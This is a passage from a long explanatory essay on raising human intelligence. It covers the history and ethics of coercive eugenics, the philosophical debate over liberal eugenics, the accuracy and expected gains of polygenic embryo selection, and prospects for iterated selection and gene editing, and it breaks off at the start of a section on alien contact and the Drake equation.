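Governments mostly tried to stop births among people they considered unfit. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. According to *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America*, the early state laws were legally flawed, so Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre in New York State, drafted a model law for states to copy. Virginia passed a version in 1924 and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, as its test case. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). *Forced sterilization of women as discrimination* quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that society could stop "those who are manifestly unfit from continuing their kind".

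The historian Paul Lombardo later showed how poor the case against Buck was. She had been raped before officials committed her, and her own lawyer was close to the people who wanted the law upheld. Witnesses had called her daughter backward as a baby, but the girl made the honour roll at school.

*Centering disability visibility in reproductive health care* reports that American states forcibly sterilised almost 70,000 people, with disabled, Black and Indigenous people heavily over-represented. The Supreme Court has never overturned *Buck v. Bell*, the ruling that allowed forced sterilisation.

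Relatives, juvenile courts and doctors often decided who was at risk of sterilisation. *Racialization and Reproduction*, a study of California's programme, explains that families or officials could commit a person to an institution, and the person could not leave until the authorities agreed. The most common label was "feebleminded". Doctors usually based it on a mental test, but they also applied it to people who did not work or behave as expected. In Utah in 1928, a teenage girl told a religious leader that a relative had repeatedly raped her, and he did not believe her. The state hospital classed her as a "moron" and sterilised her, according to *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah*. Forty-five years later, a teenage boy in another Utah institution objected violently when he learned that he was due to be sterilised, because he wanted children, but he eventually stopped resisting.

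The science behind these decisions was often little more than a description of poverty. In the same 1923 volume as the Oneida results, Arthur Estabrook of the Eugenics Record Office called a large group of poor Indianapolis families feeble-minded, citing their begging, wandering and irregular marriages. He mentioned that some of their children had done better in orphanages and other new surroundings. That should have made him doubt that the cause was hereditary, but he warned that their "germ plasms" were spreading through the Midwest.

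Sterilisation without proper consent continued into this century. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* cites an investigation that found at least 144 cases among women in California's prisons between 2005 and 2012. One prison doctor defended the expense as small compared with the welfare payments it would save.

### Germany after 1933

Germany's sterilisation law of July 1933 drew on Laughlin's model and took effect the following January. *History of Eugenics in Otorhinolaryngology* describes the conditions it covered, including "congenital feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, hereditary deafness and severe alcoholism. Special courts of one judge and two doctors decided the cases. From 1935 the law also allowed abortion on eugenic grounds.

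By 1945 the authorities had sterilised an estimated 350,000 to 400,000 people, according to *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922-1925 Study "Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity"*. Rüdin, a psychiatrist, helped to prepare the law. In his official commentary, he described his old research on schizophrenia as far more conclusive than he had previously thought, without citing any new studies, and extended the conclusion to other illnesses.

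The regime went on to murder many of the same kinds of people. Between January 1940 and August 1941 it gassed about 70,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people, and hospital staff killed many more by starvation and drugs until the end of the war. Compulsory sterilisation did not lead to murder in the United States, but in Germany the same ideology supported both policies. *Psychiatry during National Socialism* describes this ideology as ranking people by what they contributed to the economy and to the health of the nation.

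The sterilisations could not have made Germans noticeably more intelligent. The 400,000 people sterilised were roughly 1 per cent of Germans of an age to have children. If they had been exactly the lowest-scoring 1 per cent, and all of them would otherwise have had families of ordinary size, sterilising them would have raised the average IQ of the next generation by about 0.2 points. Neither assumption is close to the truth, since many of the victims had conditions unrelated to intelligence and others would never have had children. The American programmes affected a much smaller share of the population. The environmental rise in test scores over the same decades would have hidden any effect of this size.

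### Incentives in Singapore and donors in California

Singapore tried to change birth rates with rewards. In 1983 its prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complained that university-educated women were marrying late and having too few children. *Shaping the Singapore Family* (2010) explains the government's eugenic reasoning that the children these women did not have were a loss to the nation's talent pool. In 1984 the government gave children priority for school places if their mothers were graduates with three or more children. It also offered cash to poor parents with little schooling if they agreed to sterilisation after one or two children. According to TheHomeGround Asia's *Feminist flashpoints in Singapore*, the national university had already lowered its entry requirements for men, partly so that fewer of its women would remain unmarried.

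The policy was very unpopular. The ruling party lost about 13 percentage points of its vote in the election of December 1984, and the following March the government announced that it would drop the school priority scheme. Official matchmaking for graduates continued. NZPA-Reuter's *Mating of minds catches on* reported that by June 1986, 250 graduates had met partners at government tea dances, cruises and picnics. If each had two children, that would be about 1 per cent of a single year's births. So few people could not have changed the country's average intelligence, and the school scheme ended too soon for anyone to test its results. The policy harmed graduate women, whom ministers publicly blamed for their choices, and it did most harm to poor women, who had to give up having more children in return for money they needed.

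The Repository for Germinal Choice was a private sperm bank that operated in California from 1980 to 1999. Its founder, Robert Graham, had made a fortune from shatterproof spectacle lenses and believed that the gene pool was deteriorating. He obtained sperm from a few Nobel laureates and later from dozens of younger scientists, and advertised for mothers in a magazine for members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores. Slate, which published a series on the bank in 2001, counted more than 200 children, none of whom is known to have had a laureate for a father. NPO Doc's *Are we going to create superhumans?* notes that Graham neither paid the donors nor charged the women.

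The children of Graham's donors may well have gained some IQ points. With a donor whose IQ was 145 and a mother of average ability, a child's expected score would be about 111. But Graham chose donors for their achievements and did not give them all the same test. A woman who answers an advertisement in a Mensa magazine is unlikely to be average, and her home is probably unusual too. A fair test would compare the children with half-siblings born to the same mothers from ordinary donors. Graham had intended to follow the children's progress, but no such study appeared.

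Some of the children found their origins a burden. Journalists had treated Doron Blake as a prodigy and a symbol of the bank since his birth, and Slate described him at 18 as "longing to be normal". Another boy learned only at 16 that the man who raised him was not his biological father, and that his mother had used what she called "genius sperm".

### Moral objections

The most obvious loss is reproductive freedom. Whether to have children, and with whom, is among the most important decisions people make, and sterilisation takes it away permanently. A strict programme would also pressure the chosen parents to have the large families it needs. States sometimes restrict freedom to prevent serious harm, but a couple who have a child of ordinary intelligence harm nobody, so that justification doesn't apply.

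Such a programme also uses people as means to an end. Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as tools for our purposes, and the Oneida women promised to be such tools. Consent usually answers this objection, because someone who freely takes on a project has made its purpose their own. But it is hard to know how freely members consented at Oneida. They could leave, as Jones and Hawley did, but they had signed their pledges believing that Noyes was God's representative.

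People the programme rejects suffer from more than childlessness. If the ranking is public, they, their relatives and their neighbours learn that its organisers think the country would be better off without more people like them. The ranking can also make others less willing to pay for their schooling and care. Based on such rankings, American institutions locked people up and the German government killed people.

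The objection is harder to state for the children who are born. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that deciding which parents should have children, or when, usually changes which child is born. Someone born because of a breeding programme would not otherwise have existed, so if their life is worth living, it is difficult to say that the selection made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The problem does not excuse what happens after birth, such as separating toddlers from their mothers or presenting a baby to the press as a future genius. There is also still reason to avoid selecting variants that bring illness along with intelligence.

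Finally, someone has to define merit, and that gives them great power. Noyes valued spiritual maturity, which he was thought to have more of than anyone else, and Singapore's politicians, who were graduates themselves, valued degrees. A programme that lasted for centuries would also let its managers shape the character of later generations, and a government might breed for obedience because obedient people are easier to govern.

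### The case for free selection

Some philosophers think these objections apply to coercion but not to selection itself. In *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), Nicholas Agar argues that the old eugenicists went wrong by imposing the state's idea of a good human being on everyone. A liberal state would let parents choose their children's traits according to their own values. His main argument is that parents may try to make a child more intelligent through diet and schooling, so they should also be free to use a genetic method that is equally safe and has the same result. But he would not let parents choose traits that would leave the child less able to pursue a life different from the one they have in mind.

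Julian Savulescu goes further in *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), arguing that parents have a moral reason, not merely a right, to select the child who can expect the best life among the children they could have. Some inherited traits that are not diseases affect how well a life goes, and he thinks intelligence is one of them because it helps with almost any plan a person might adopt. If parents can learn which possible child is likely to be more intelligent, he thinks they should take that into account. The argument avoids the non-identity problem because it does not depend on a worse choice harming anyone. Savulescu allows other people to advise and persuade the parents but not to force them.

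Much depends on whether greater intelligence makes a person's own life better. People with higher intelligence test scores tend to be healthier and richer, but the link with happiness is weak.

Neither philosopher is defending a breeding programme. Savulescu's principle concerns the children that one couple could have, so it gives nobody a reason to remain childless for the sake of the national average. *Defending eugenics* does consider the population's inheritance, and suggests that ambitious women who adopt children or keep pets instead of having babies may be examples of "pathological altruism", because their choices could harm the gene pool in the long run. Singapore's government took a similar view of its graduates. When the aim is to improve a population, a free decision not to take part looks like a problem.

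### Replies to the liberal view

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas argues that people whose parents designed their genes might be unable to see their lives as wholly their own. A teenager can argue with her parents about her upbringing and reject much of it, but she can't do the same with genes they chose before she was born. The usual response is that children don't choose their genes when chance determines them either. Habermas thinks the parents' intention makes the difference, because they choose the genes with expectations for the child. His argument is strongest for narrow talents, such as a gift for the violin, and weaker for general intelligence, which would help a child pursue plans her parents never considered.

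Michael Sandel is more concerned with what selection does to the parents. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007) he describes children as gifts, and says that parenthood teaches people an "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William May. He thinks parents who choose their children's talents are trying to master something they should learn to accept. Sandel does not object to medicine, which he sees as restoring natural abilities, but critics doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between restoring abilities and improving them. He also predicts that people would blame parents for traits they had failed to select, and that successful people would feel less obligation to share with the unlucky if they no longer thought of talent as luck. There is little evidence for or against these predictions.

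Robert Sparrow doubts that Savulescu's version is as liberal as it looks. *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011) argues that a duty to have the child with the best prospects would require parents to choose whatever traits their society rewards. In a racist society, that could mean choosing lighter skin. If all parents did their duty, they would make much the same choices, as though a government had issued instructions. And if the benefits to children were so large, it would be hard to explain why the state should never compel parents to follow it. Savulescu can reply that there are many kinds of good life, that parents may have stronger reasons to choose otherwise, and that the remedy for racism is to change society. These replies make the duty more humane, but they also make it less useful as a guide to which child to choose.

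Sparrow also argued in *Yesterday's Child* (2019), an essay about gene editing, that steady improvement would make each group of enhanced children obsolete when the next arrived. Breeding would have the same effect more slowly, from one generation to the next. With a gain of 13 points each time, each generation's average would be almost a standard deviation below that of its children.

### If every choice were free

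If everyone in the programme took part freely, that would remove the objection about reproductive rights and most of the objection about using people as means. People would not be taking part freely if they were offered money they were too poor to refuse, or if they were pressed to join by leaders who claimed to speak for God.

Even in a voluntary scheme, the children would have had no choice. How serious that is depends mainly on how their parents treat them, and a voluntary scheme would not protect parents from their own expectations. People with disabilities could also lose public sympathy and support if most parents selected against their conditions, even if no official had called them unfit.

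Customers, and the companies that decide what to offer them, would define merit instead of officials. *On city life, the history of science, and the genetics of race*, a blog essay, criticises the belief that ethical problems disappear once the market is in charge, and predicts that wealthy white families would benefit first. If more intelligent people earn more and use the money to buy selection for their children, their families' advantage could grow with each generation.

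Agar objected to the goal itself in *Humanity's End* (2010), arguing against enhancing people far beyond present human abilities. He thought that such people would lose touch with much of what gives human lives their value, and that they might come to treat ordinary humans as less important than themselves. This objection would apply to a population with a mean IQ of 200, even if its ancestors had chosen one another freely, but not to modest selection by parents.

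## Can embryo selection or gene editing replace generations of breeding?

Selective breeding raises intelligence by deciding who becomes a parent, which causes most of its harm. Embryo selection means choosing among one couple's possible children instead. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb, so a couple with several embryos must decide which to transfer first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, doctors at first picked the embryo that looked healthiest, and later tested for severe conditions such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. In 2021 the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby whose parents had used predictions that combine many genes. Other companies now sell such predictions for intelligence.

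Embryo selection also saves time. A breeder who wants to pick the most intelligent of ten siblings has to wait until they are old enough to test, while a laboratory can compare ten embryos within days of fertilisation.

### How geneticists build a polygenic score

The predictions are polygenic scores, which add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. To estimate those effects, geneticists collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. At each place where DNA commonly varies, they compare people with zero, one or two copies of a particular variant and estimate how much the average test result changes with each copy, after adjusting for age, sex and broad ancestry. A study of more than 430,000 people linked 608 common variants to cognitive ability.

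Variants that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant that does nothing will appear to have an effect if it sits beside one that does. Statistical methods divide the credit among neighbours and shrink any estimate that could easily be due to chance. The score is then a weighted sum:

S = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_M x_M

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant a person carries, b₁ is the estimated effect of each copy, and M is the number of variants, which can be in the millions. An embryo with two copies of a variant worth +0.2 IQ points and one copy of a variant worth −0.1 gets +0.3 points from those two variants. The formula is the same for embryos and adults, and a laboratory needs only a few of an embryo's cells to apply it.

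Geneticists measure a score's accuracy by r, its correlation with the trait. The square of r is the share of the trait's variation that the score accounts for, so a score with r = 0.45 accounts for about 20 per cent.

### How well do the scores tell siblings apart?

Embryos from the same couple are siblings, so a genetic score helps parents choose among them only if it predicts differences between siblings. Among unrelated people, part of a score's accuracy comes from genetic variants that are linked to where people grow up and go to school, which also complicates estimates of heritability. A couple's embryos would go to the same schools whichever variants they carried, so that part of the accuracy doesn't help the parents choose. *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) quotes a warning that companies' headline results "will be large overestimates"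 unless they have checked their scores within families.

*What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) describes a King's College London study of British twins in which about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families, and so was lost when siblings were compared. The study used 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins, who are the same age but genetically no more alike than other siblings. The scores' correlation with general ability in early adulthood was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 within twin pairs. For adult height, the correlation fell much less, from 0.61 to 0.53. Height depends less on the family a child grows up in, which suggests that social advantage explains much of the loss for intelligence. Adjusting for the families' social and economic position removed a good deal of that loss.

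In April 2026, researchers at Herasight, an American company that sells embryo scores, reported a much smaller loss. They built a score from UK Biobank data and tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs they had excluded from the training data. The score's correlation with the Biobank's short reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 between siblings, a loss of about an eighth.

Herasight's researchers then corrected for the test's low reliability, about 0.61, by dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability, 0.78. This raised the correlation when comparing siblings from 0.36 to 0.46. The corrected correlation is the right one for embryo selection because parents want a more able child, not one who is lucky on the day of a test. But the correction removes only random error, so the result still includes any skill specific to this kind of question. To address this, the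 researchers fitted a model to several different tests at once, which gave 0.44.

They also tested the score on 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten, who had taken a different and longer set of tests. The corrected correlation was 0.41, although with so few pairs the true figure could be about 0.1 higher or lower. Combining it with the British result gave 0.45. The American result is evidence that Herasight had not merely tuned its score to one British test.

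Outsiders can't reproduce the score, which is the main reason for caution. The researchers who reported these results all work for Herasight and own shares in it, and they withheld the full algorithm because the company sells it. All three of the journal's reviewers asked for the details. When the company refused, one recommended rejection, and the editors published the paper with a note that nobody could independently verify the reported accuracy. The researchers did run the same checks on a second score, built from public data, and reported that it supported their general conclusions.

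Test error alone can't explain the gap between the two sets of results. Correcting the twins' 0.15 for it would raise the figure to perhaps 0.17 or 0.2. The British twin study used an older score, and its estimate also has a wide margin of error because only about 1,060 pairs had taken the ability tests. Herasight's higher figure is plausible, since its researchers had more data and combined results from several related traits. The company could settle the matter by scoring siblings whose test results only an independent group had seen.

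These figures would be lower for most of the world's families, because the scores are based mainly on data from people of European descent. In Herasight's American sample, the score kept about 66 per cent of its correlation among African Americans and about 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the latter estimate comes from only 136 children.

### What parents gain from the best of ten embryos

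The expected gain in IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is approximately

gain = E(n) × r × 15/√2

E(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. A rise of one standard deviation in the score goes with a rise of r × 15 IQ points.

The √2 is there because siblings differ less than strangers do. Only half of a population's additive genetic variation is among children of the same parents, so the variance of the score among one couple's embryos is half that in the population, and the standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2. With r = 0.45, one standard deviation among the embryos is 4.8 IQ points, and the best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations, or about 7 points, above the couple's average.

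Many of the embryos will not become children. If the highest-scoring embryo fails to implant or is miscarried, the parents move on to the second-highest and lose part of the advantage. The third column of the table assumes that each embryo has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and averages only over couples who have a child.

| Embryos | Gain with r = 0.45 | Same, if half of transfers fail | Gain with r = 0.15, no failures |
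|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 3 | 4.0 points | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 5.6 points | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |

Few couples will be on the bottom row, because ten embryos is near the top of what IVF produces. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), from the fertility doctors' society ASRM, warns that many cycles yield too few embryos for ranking to make a meaningful difference. Some patients have only one embryo with a normal set of chromosomes, so they gain nothing from selection. A woman can go through more cycles to get more embryos, but each cycle requires another course of hormone injections and another surgical procedure to collect eggs.

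Better scores would help only up to a point, because even a perfect genetic score could not correlate with ability more strongly than the square root of heritability. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos could gain at most 9 IQ points using the common variants that existing tests can detect. If heritability were 0.5 and every additive effect were known, the limit would be 11.5 points. If Herasight's figure is correct, existing scores already deliver more than 60 per cent of what this method could achieve.

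### The dispute over Nucleus Genomics

The best-known seller of IQ predictions for embryos is Nucleus Genomics, a New York start-up. In its June 2025 press release launching the service, carried by Fitt Insider, the company offered parents comparisons of up to 20 embryos on cognitive ability and more than 900 hereditary conditions. The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF, according to *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026).

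In September 2026 Nucleus released a new model and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the exact figure, 14.3 points, is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without the service, parents would get an embryo with about an average score, not the lowest, so the gain from selection would be half the gap, about 7.2 points. With five embryos, the gap is 10.8 points and the gain is about 5.4.

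These numbers fit the formula. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank and reported that it explained 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. That corresponds to r = 0.44, which gives a gap of 14.3 points for ten embryos. Two competing companies have reached nearly the same accuracy, although both relied heavily on the same British database and both profit from a high figure.

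Press reports have made the disagreement about the gain look larger than it is. A Startup Fortune article, reprinted in Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*, says the real benefit is nearer five points than fourteen, but five is the company's own estimate for five embryos. The article also cites older research that predicted 2.5 points for the best of five. The formula gives 2.5 when r is about 0.2, so the older estimate is lower because the scores of the time were weaker.

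Embryo selection can raise IQ on average without reliably identifying the embryo that would have the highest IQ. If r is 0.45 and siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.45, a typical value, the highest-scoring of ten embryos would grow up to have the highest IQ of the ten only about one time in four. A random choice would succeed one time in ten. Parents would often pass over an embryo that would have become a more able child, without ever finding out.

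On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus Genomics change or drop its advertisements making this kind of claim. It found that the company's evidence did not show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, Radar Digital reports. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) adds that the ruling also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) still listed intelligence among the traits the company offered to predict.

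The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) goes further, calling polygenic embryo testing unproven even for disease and saying that clinics should not offer it outside supervised research. The committee considers choosing embryos for intelligence or height outside the scope of reproductive medicine and declines to discuss it, so it has not judged whether polygenic scores for IQ work. But several of its concerns about disease scores also apply to IQ scores. Researchers estimate the effects of variants in adults who grew up decades ago, and those effects may be different for children born now. A variant can also influence several traits, so parents who select for one may change another without knowing it.

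Herasight's researchers looked for side effects of this second kind and found few. Siblings with higher scores for cognitive ability tended to have better general health and less often had high blood pressure, and there was no link with happiness. American children with higher scores did not have more autistic symptoms, a link some geneticists had feared. However, that comparison was between children from different families, so social advantage could have hidden a harmful effect. The strongest evidence would come from children whose parents selected them as embryos, and the first of those are still at primary school.

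No federal rule in the United States prevents companies from selling these predictions, while Britain prohibits choosing embryos for non-medical traits. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) calls the technology "in desperate need of regulation". Americans' views on embryo scoring depend on its purpose. In a survey by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, *Public Views on Polygenic Screening of Embryos* (2023), nearly four in ten Americans said they would probably use embryo scores to improve a child's chance of attending a top university, if they were already having IVF and the scores were free. About two thirds would pay for a test-preparation course for that purpose. The Startup Fortune article reports that Americans who disapprove of embryo scoring mainly fear a return of eugenics, and that health professionals want to limit it to medical conditions.

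### Would embryo selection be faster than breeding?

The gains from embryo selection add up over generations, because children pass on the variants their parents selected. If every family chose the best of ten embryos and gained 7.3 points each time, average IQ would rise by 100 points in about 14 generations, or nearly 400 years. Allowing for failed transfers, it would take 19 generations, or more than 500 years. A breeding programme that allowed only the top tenth of people to have children would be faster, taking 220 to 280 years. Embryo selection excludes nobody from parenthood, however, and a breeding programme that met the same condition would take about 4,500 years.

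So far the effect on any population is negligible. Komando puts IVF at about 2 per cent of American births. If all of those parents could choose the best of ten embryos, the average IQ of American newborns would rise by about 0.15 points.

Selection could have a larger effect on the number of exceptional people. Among children who gained 7.3 IQ points from it, scores of 160 or more would be about four times as common as in the general population. A country that offered good selection to everyone might therefore have several times as many outstanding scientists after one generation. But none of them would be likely to exceed the human record, because adding a few points to an ordinary family's expected range would still leave it below 195.

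### Repeating selection in the laboratory

Most of the delay in both breeding and ordinary embryo selection is the 28 years between one generation and the next. Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to shorten that interval to months. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described it in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). The procedure has four steps:

1. Create a batch of embryos, read their DNA, and keep those with the highest polygenic scores.
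2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, a process called in vitro gametogenesis.
3. Fertilise those eggs with sperm from other chosen embryos to make a new batch.
4. Repeat as often as desired, then transfer an embryo from the last batch to a womb.

No child is born until the final generation. That child's genetic parents would be two embryos that never developed beyond a few days, and its grandparents might be embryos too.

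Shulman and Bostrom's table of gains assumes that scientists know every additive genetic effect and that heritability is 0.5. Genetic differences among one couple's embryos then have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.5/2), or 7.5 IQ points. Selection using existing genetic scores would produce smaller gains, so the last column repeats the calculation with r = 0.45.

| Selection | Gain in Shulman and Bostrom | Gain with r = 0.45 |
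|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 12.0 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.5 points |
| Best of 10, five rounds | under 65 points | up to 37 points |
| Best of 10, ten rounds | under 130 points | up to 73 points |

Repeating the selection increases the gain far more than choosing from a bigger batch. Going from ten embryos to a thousand in a single round slightly more than doubles the gain, because the largest of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws. Splitting the same thousand embryos into a hundred batches of ten would allow several rounds, each starting from the level the last one reached.

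After ten rounds of iterated selection with no loss of accuracy, children of average ancestry would have a mean IQ of about 173. With a standard deviation of perhaps 14 points, roughly 6 per cent of them would exceed 195, the likely maximum today. In theory, iterated selection could therefore produce many people of superhuman intelligence within a human lifetime. Breeding from the top tenth would take roughly 160 to 200 years to raise the average by the same 73 points, although a large programme might produce its first person above 195 after about a century. Iterated selection has the same ceiling as breeding because it uses the same existing genetic variants.

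Existing scores would probably lose accuracy long before the tenth round. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves and are useful only because they are usually inherited with a variant that has one. Chromosomes exchange segments each time an egg or sperm forms, which separates some of these pairs. After several rounds, the laboratory would increasingly be selecting for markers that had been separated from the variants they once helped predict.

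Cattle breeders face the same problem, and they solve it by measuring the milk yield of each new generation and updating their scores. The laboratory couldn't do this, because embryos can't take an IQ test. It would have to complete all its rounds using effects estimated in ordinary people, and would discover any mistake only after the children had grown up. Side effects would also accumulate, so a harm too small to notice after one round of selection could be ten times as large after ten.

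The procedure would also need many donors. If all the embryos came from one couple, the second round would cross brothers with sisters, and the offspring would be severely inbred. Avoiding any shared ancestors takes 32 donors for five rounds and 1,024 for ten. After ten rounds, each donor would contribute about 0.1 per cent of the final child's genes, so few couples would regard the child as theirs. A couple could combine their own egg with sperm from the laboratory line, but that child would inherit only half of the gain.

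### Eggs from stem cells

Iterated selection is impossible until scientists can turn human stem cells into working eggs and sperm, as they have with mouse stem cells. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) recounts that in 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy pups that later had young of their own.

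Conception, an American company, announced in June 2026 that it had made early human egg cells. Its scientists converted blood cells into stem cells, then guided some towards becoming eggs and others towards becoming the supporting cells of an ovary. Together the cells formed miniature ovaries. Inside them, the future eggs began meiosis, the cell division that leaves an egg with one set of chromosomes instead of two. Each future egg also became enclosed in a follicle, the structure in the ovary where an egg grows.

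These are primary oocytes, the kind of egg cell that a girl already has in her ovaries at birth. They cannot yet make an embryo. Conception acknowledges that it still has to grow them to maturity, and that the process has been far easier in mice than in larger animals. The cells must then complete meiosis without losing or gaining chromosomes, a step that often goes wrong even in natural human eggs. Researchers would then have to show that the resulting embryos develop normally. Iterated selection also needs laboratory-grown human sperm.

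Shulman and Bostrom expected each laboratory generation to take six months or less. This may be too optimistic for humans. A fetus needs about five months to form its first follicles, and a follicle takes several more months to grow from its resting state to ovulation. Unless laboratories can speed up these stages, each generation will take about a year.

In vitro gametogenesis would be valuable to parents even without repeated rounds of selection. The company Conception aims to help women who can't produce eggs, and its method would end the shortage of embryos and remove the need for hormone injections and surgery. With existing scores, a couple choosing from a hundred embryos would gain about 12 points, compared with 5.6 if they chose from five.

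### Editing genes directly

Embryo selection can only choose among the combinations that chance produces from the parents' genes, whereas editing could in principle change any variant. However, a large gain would require many edits. In Stephen Hsu's illustration, where 10,000 variants each have a small effect, switching one unfavourable variant to its better form adds about 0.3 IQ points. It would take about 23 successful edits to match the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos, and about 300 to raise a child's expected IQ by 100 points.

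Even those figures assume that the editor knows which variants to change. Selection doesn't require this, because an embryo inherits a whole stretch of DNA, including both the marker in the score and whatever causes the effect. Editing changes only the marker, so it does nothing if the cause is a neighbouring variant. At most of the places in the genome linked to intelligence, any of several neighbouring variants could be the cause. If an editor guessed correctly one time in four, matching embryo selection would take about 90 edits instead of 23, and most of them would expose the embryo to risk for no benefit.

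Some rare variants have much larger effects. Geneticists have linked rare damaging variants in 26 genes to lower cognitive ability, and repairing one could help a child considerably. But most people don't carry these variants, so repairing them would bring a few children closer to the average and do little to raise the top of the range.

Every edit also risks an unintended change elsewhere in the DNA. If each edit has a chance p of causing a serious one, the chance of at least one in m edits is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With a risk of 1 per cent per edit, an embryo that received 300 edits would have a 95 per cent chance of serious damage. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would still be 26 per cent. An error rate that doctors might accept when correcting one fatal mutation would be unacceptable for hundreds of changes to a healthy embryo.

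Experiments on embryos have so far involved only a handful of changes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of children whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV, and he later went to prison for three years. His method, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. The repair often goes wrong, and in one later experiment on embryos it destroyed the entire chromosome that contained the target.

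Base editing is a newer method that changes a single DNA letter without cutting both strands. In June 2026 Dieter Egli and his colleagues at Columbia University reported using it to edit three genes in early human embryos, with no intention of starting a pregnancy. One gene affects cholesterol and the other two affect a form of haemoglobin that can ease sickle cell disease. According to Singularity Hub, the team found no widespread damage to the DNA, but many embryos were mosaics, in which some cells had the edit and others did not, and in some embryos the edited cells stopped dividing. Egli said of using the method in patients, "You can't use it." Nucleus plans to help pay for the next stage of his research.

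Mosaic embryos are especially hard to screen because doctors cannot check every cell without destroying the embryo. The few cells they sample might be edited perfectly when the rest of the embryo is not. Scientists could avoid this problem by editing stem cells, growing a colony from a single cell, reading its whole genome, and making eggs or sperm only from colonies without errors. They could also add the edits a few at a time and check after each step. This approach would make hundreds of edits much more feasible, but like iterated selection, it depends on in vitro gametogenesis. Learning to make mature eggs and sperm from human stem cells would therefore make both methods possible, though scientists would still be uncertain which variants to edit.

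### When could the first adults start work?

None of these methods shortens childhood, so a person would still need about 20 years to grow up and usually several more to qualify as a researcher. The table gives the earliest plausible dates, assuming laboratories can make working human eggs and sperm by 2030. This is optimistic because it leaves almost no time for the animal studies and legal changes that any responsible country would require before allowing a pregnancy.

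| Method | First births | Aged 20 | Average gain with existing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten IVF embryos, chosen now | 2027 | 2047 | 5 to 7 points |
| Best of 100 embryos from laboratory-made eggs | 2031 | 2051 | up to 12 points |
| Iterated selection, five rounds of six months | 2033 | 2053 | up to 37 points |
| Iterated selection, ten rounds of a year | 2041 | 2061 | up to 73 points |

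The table has no row for editing genes to raise intelligence because scientists don't yet know which several hundred changes to make. A few children whose parents chose embryos by predicted IQ before 2027 will grow up slightly earlier than the first row indicates, but their average advantage is too small to count as superhuman.

Among these methods, only the longer form of iterated selection offers a reasonable chance of passing the human record, and the first people born through it would begin research in the 2060s if everything went well. A more cautious approach would take decades longer. If scientists waited to test the first children of the five-round procedure at 16 before correcting the genetic scores used for selection and trying again, the second group would be born around 2050 and reach adulthood around 2070.

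## How long might we wait to meet an alien intelligence?

The dates for breeding and embryo selection depend on when people start. Superhuman alien minds, if there are any, already exist, but nobody on Earth can decide when to meet them. "Contact" could mean detecting a sign of alien technology, receiving a message, exchanging questions and answers with its senders, or meeting them in person, and the waits for these events are very different.

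In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has a few hundred billion stars, so even a small chance of intelligent life at each one would produce many civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around ten million years. The galaxy is about a thousand times older than that, so a civilisation only slightly older than ours, by cosmic standards, could already be here. Some people suggest that civilisations destroy themselves or hide, but this would explain their absence only if it were true of almost all of them. If 99 per cent of a million civilisations destroyed themselves, 10,000 would be left.

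### The Drake equation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down a formula for N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that we could detect now:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

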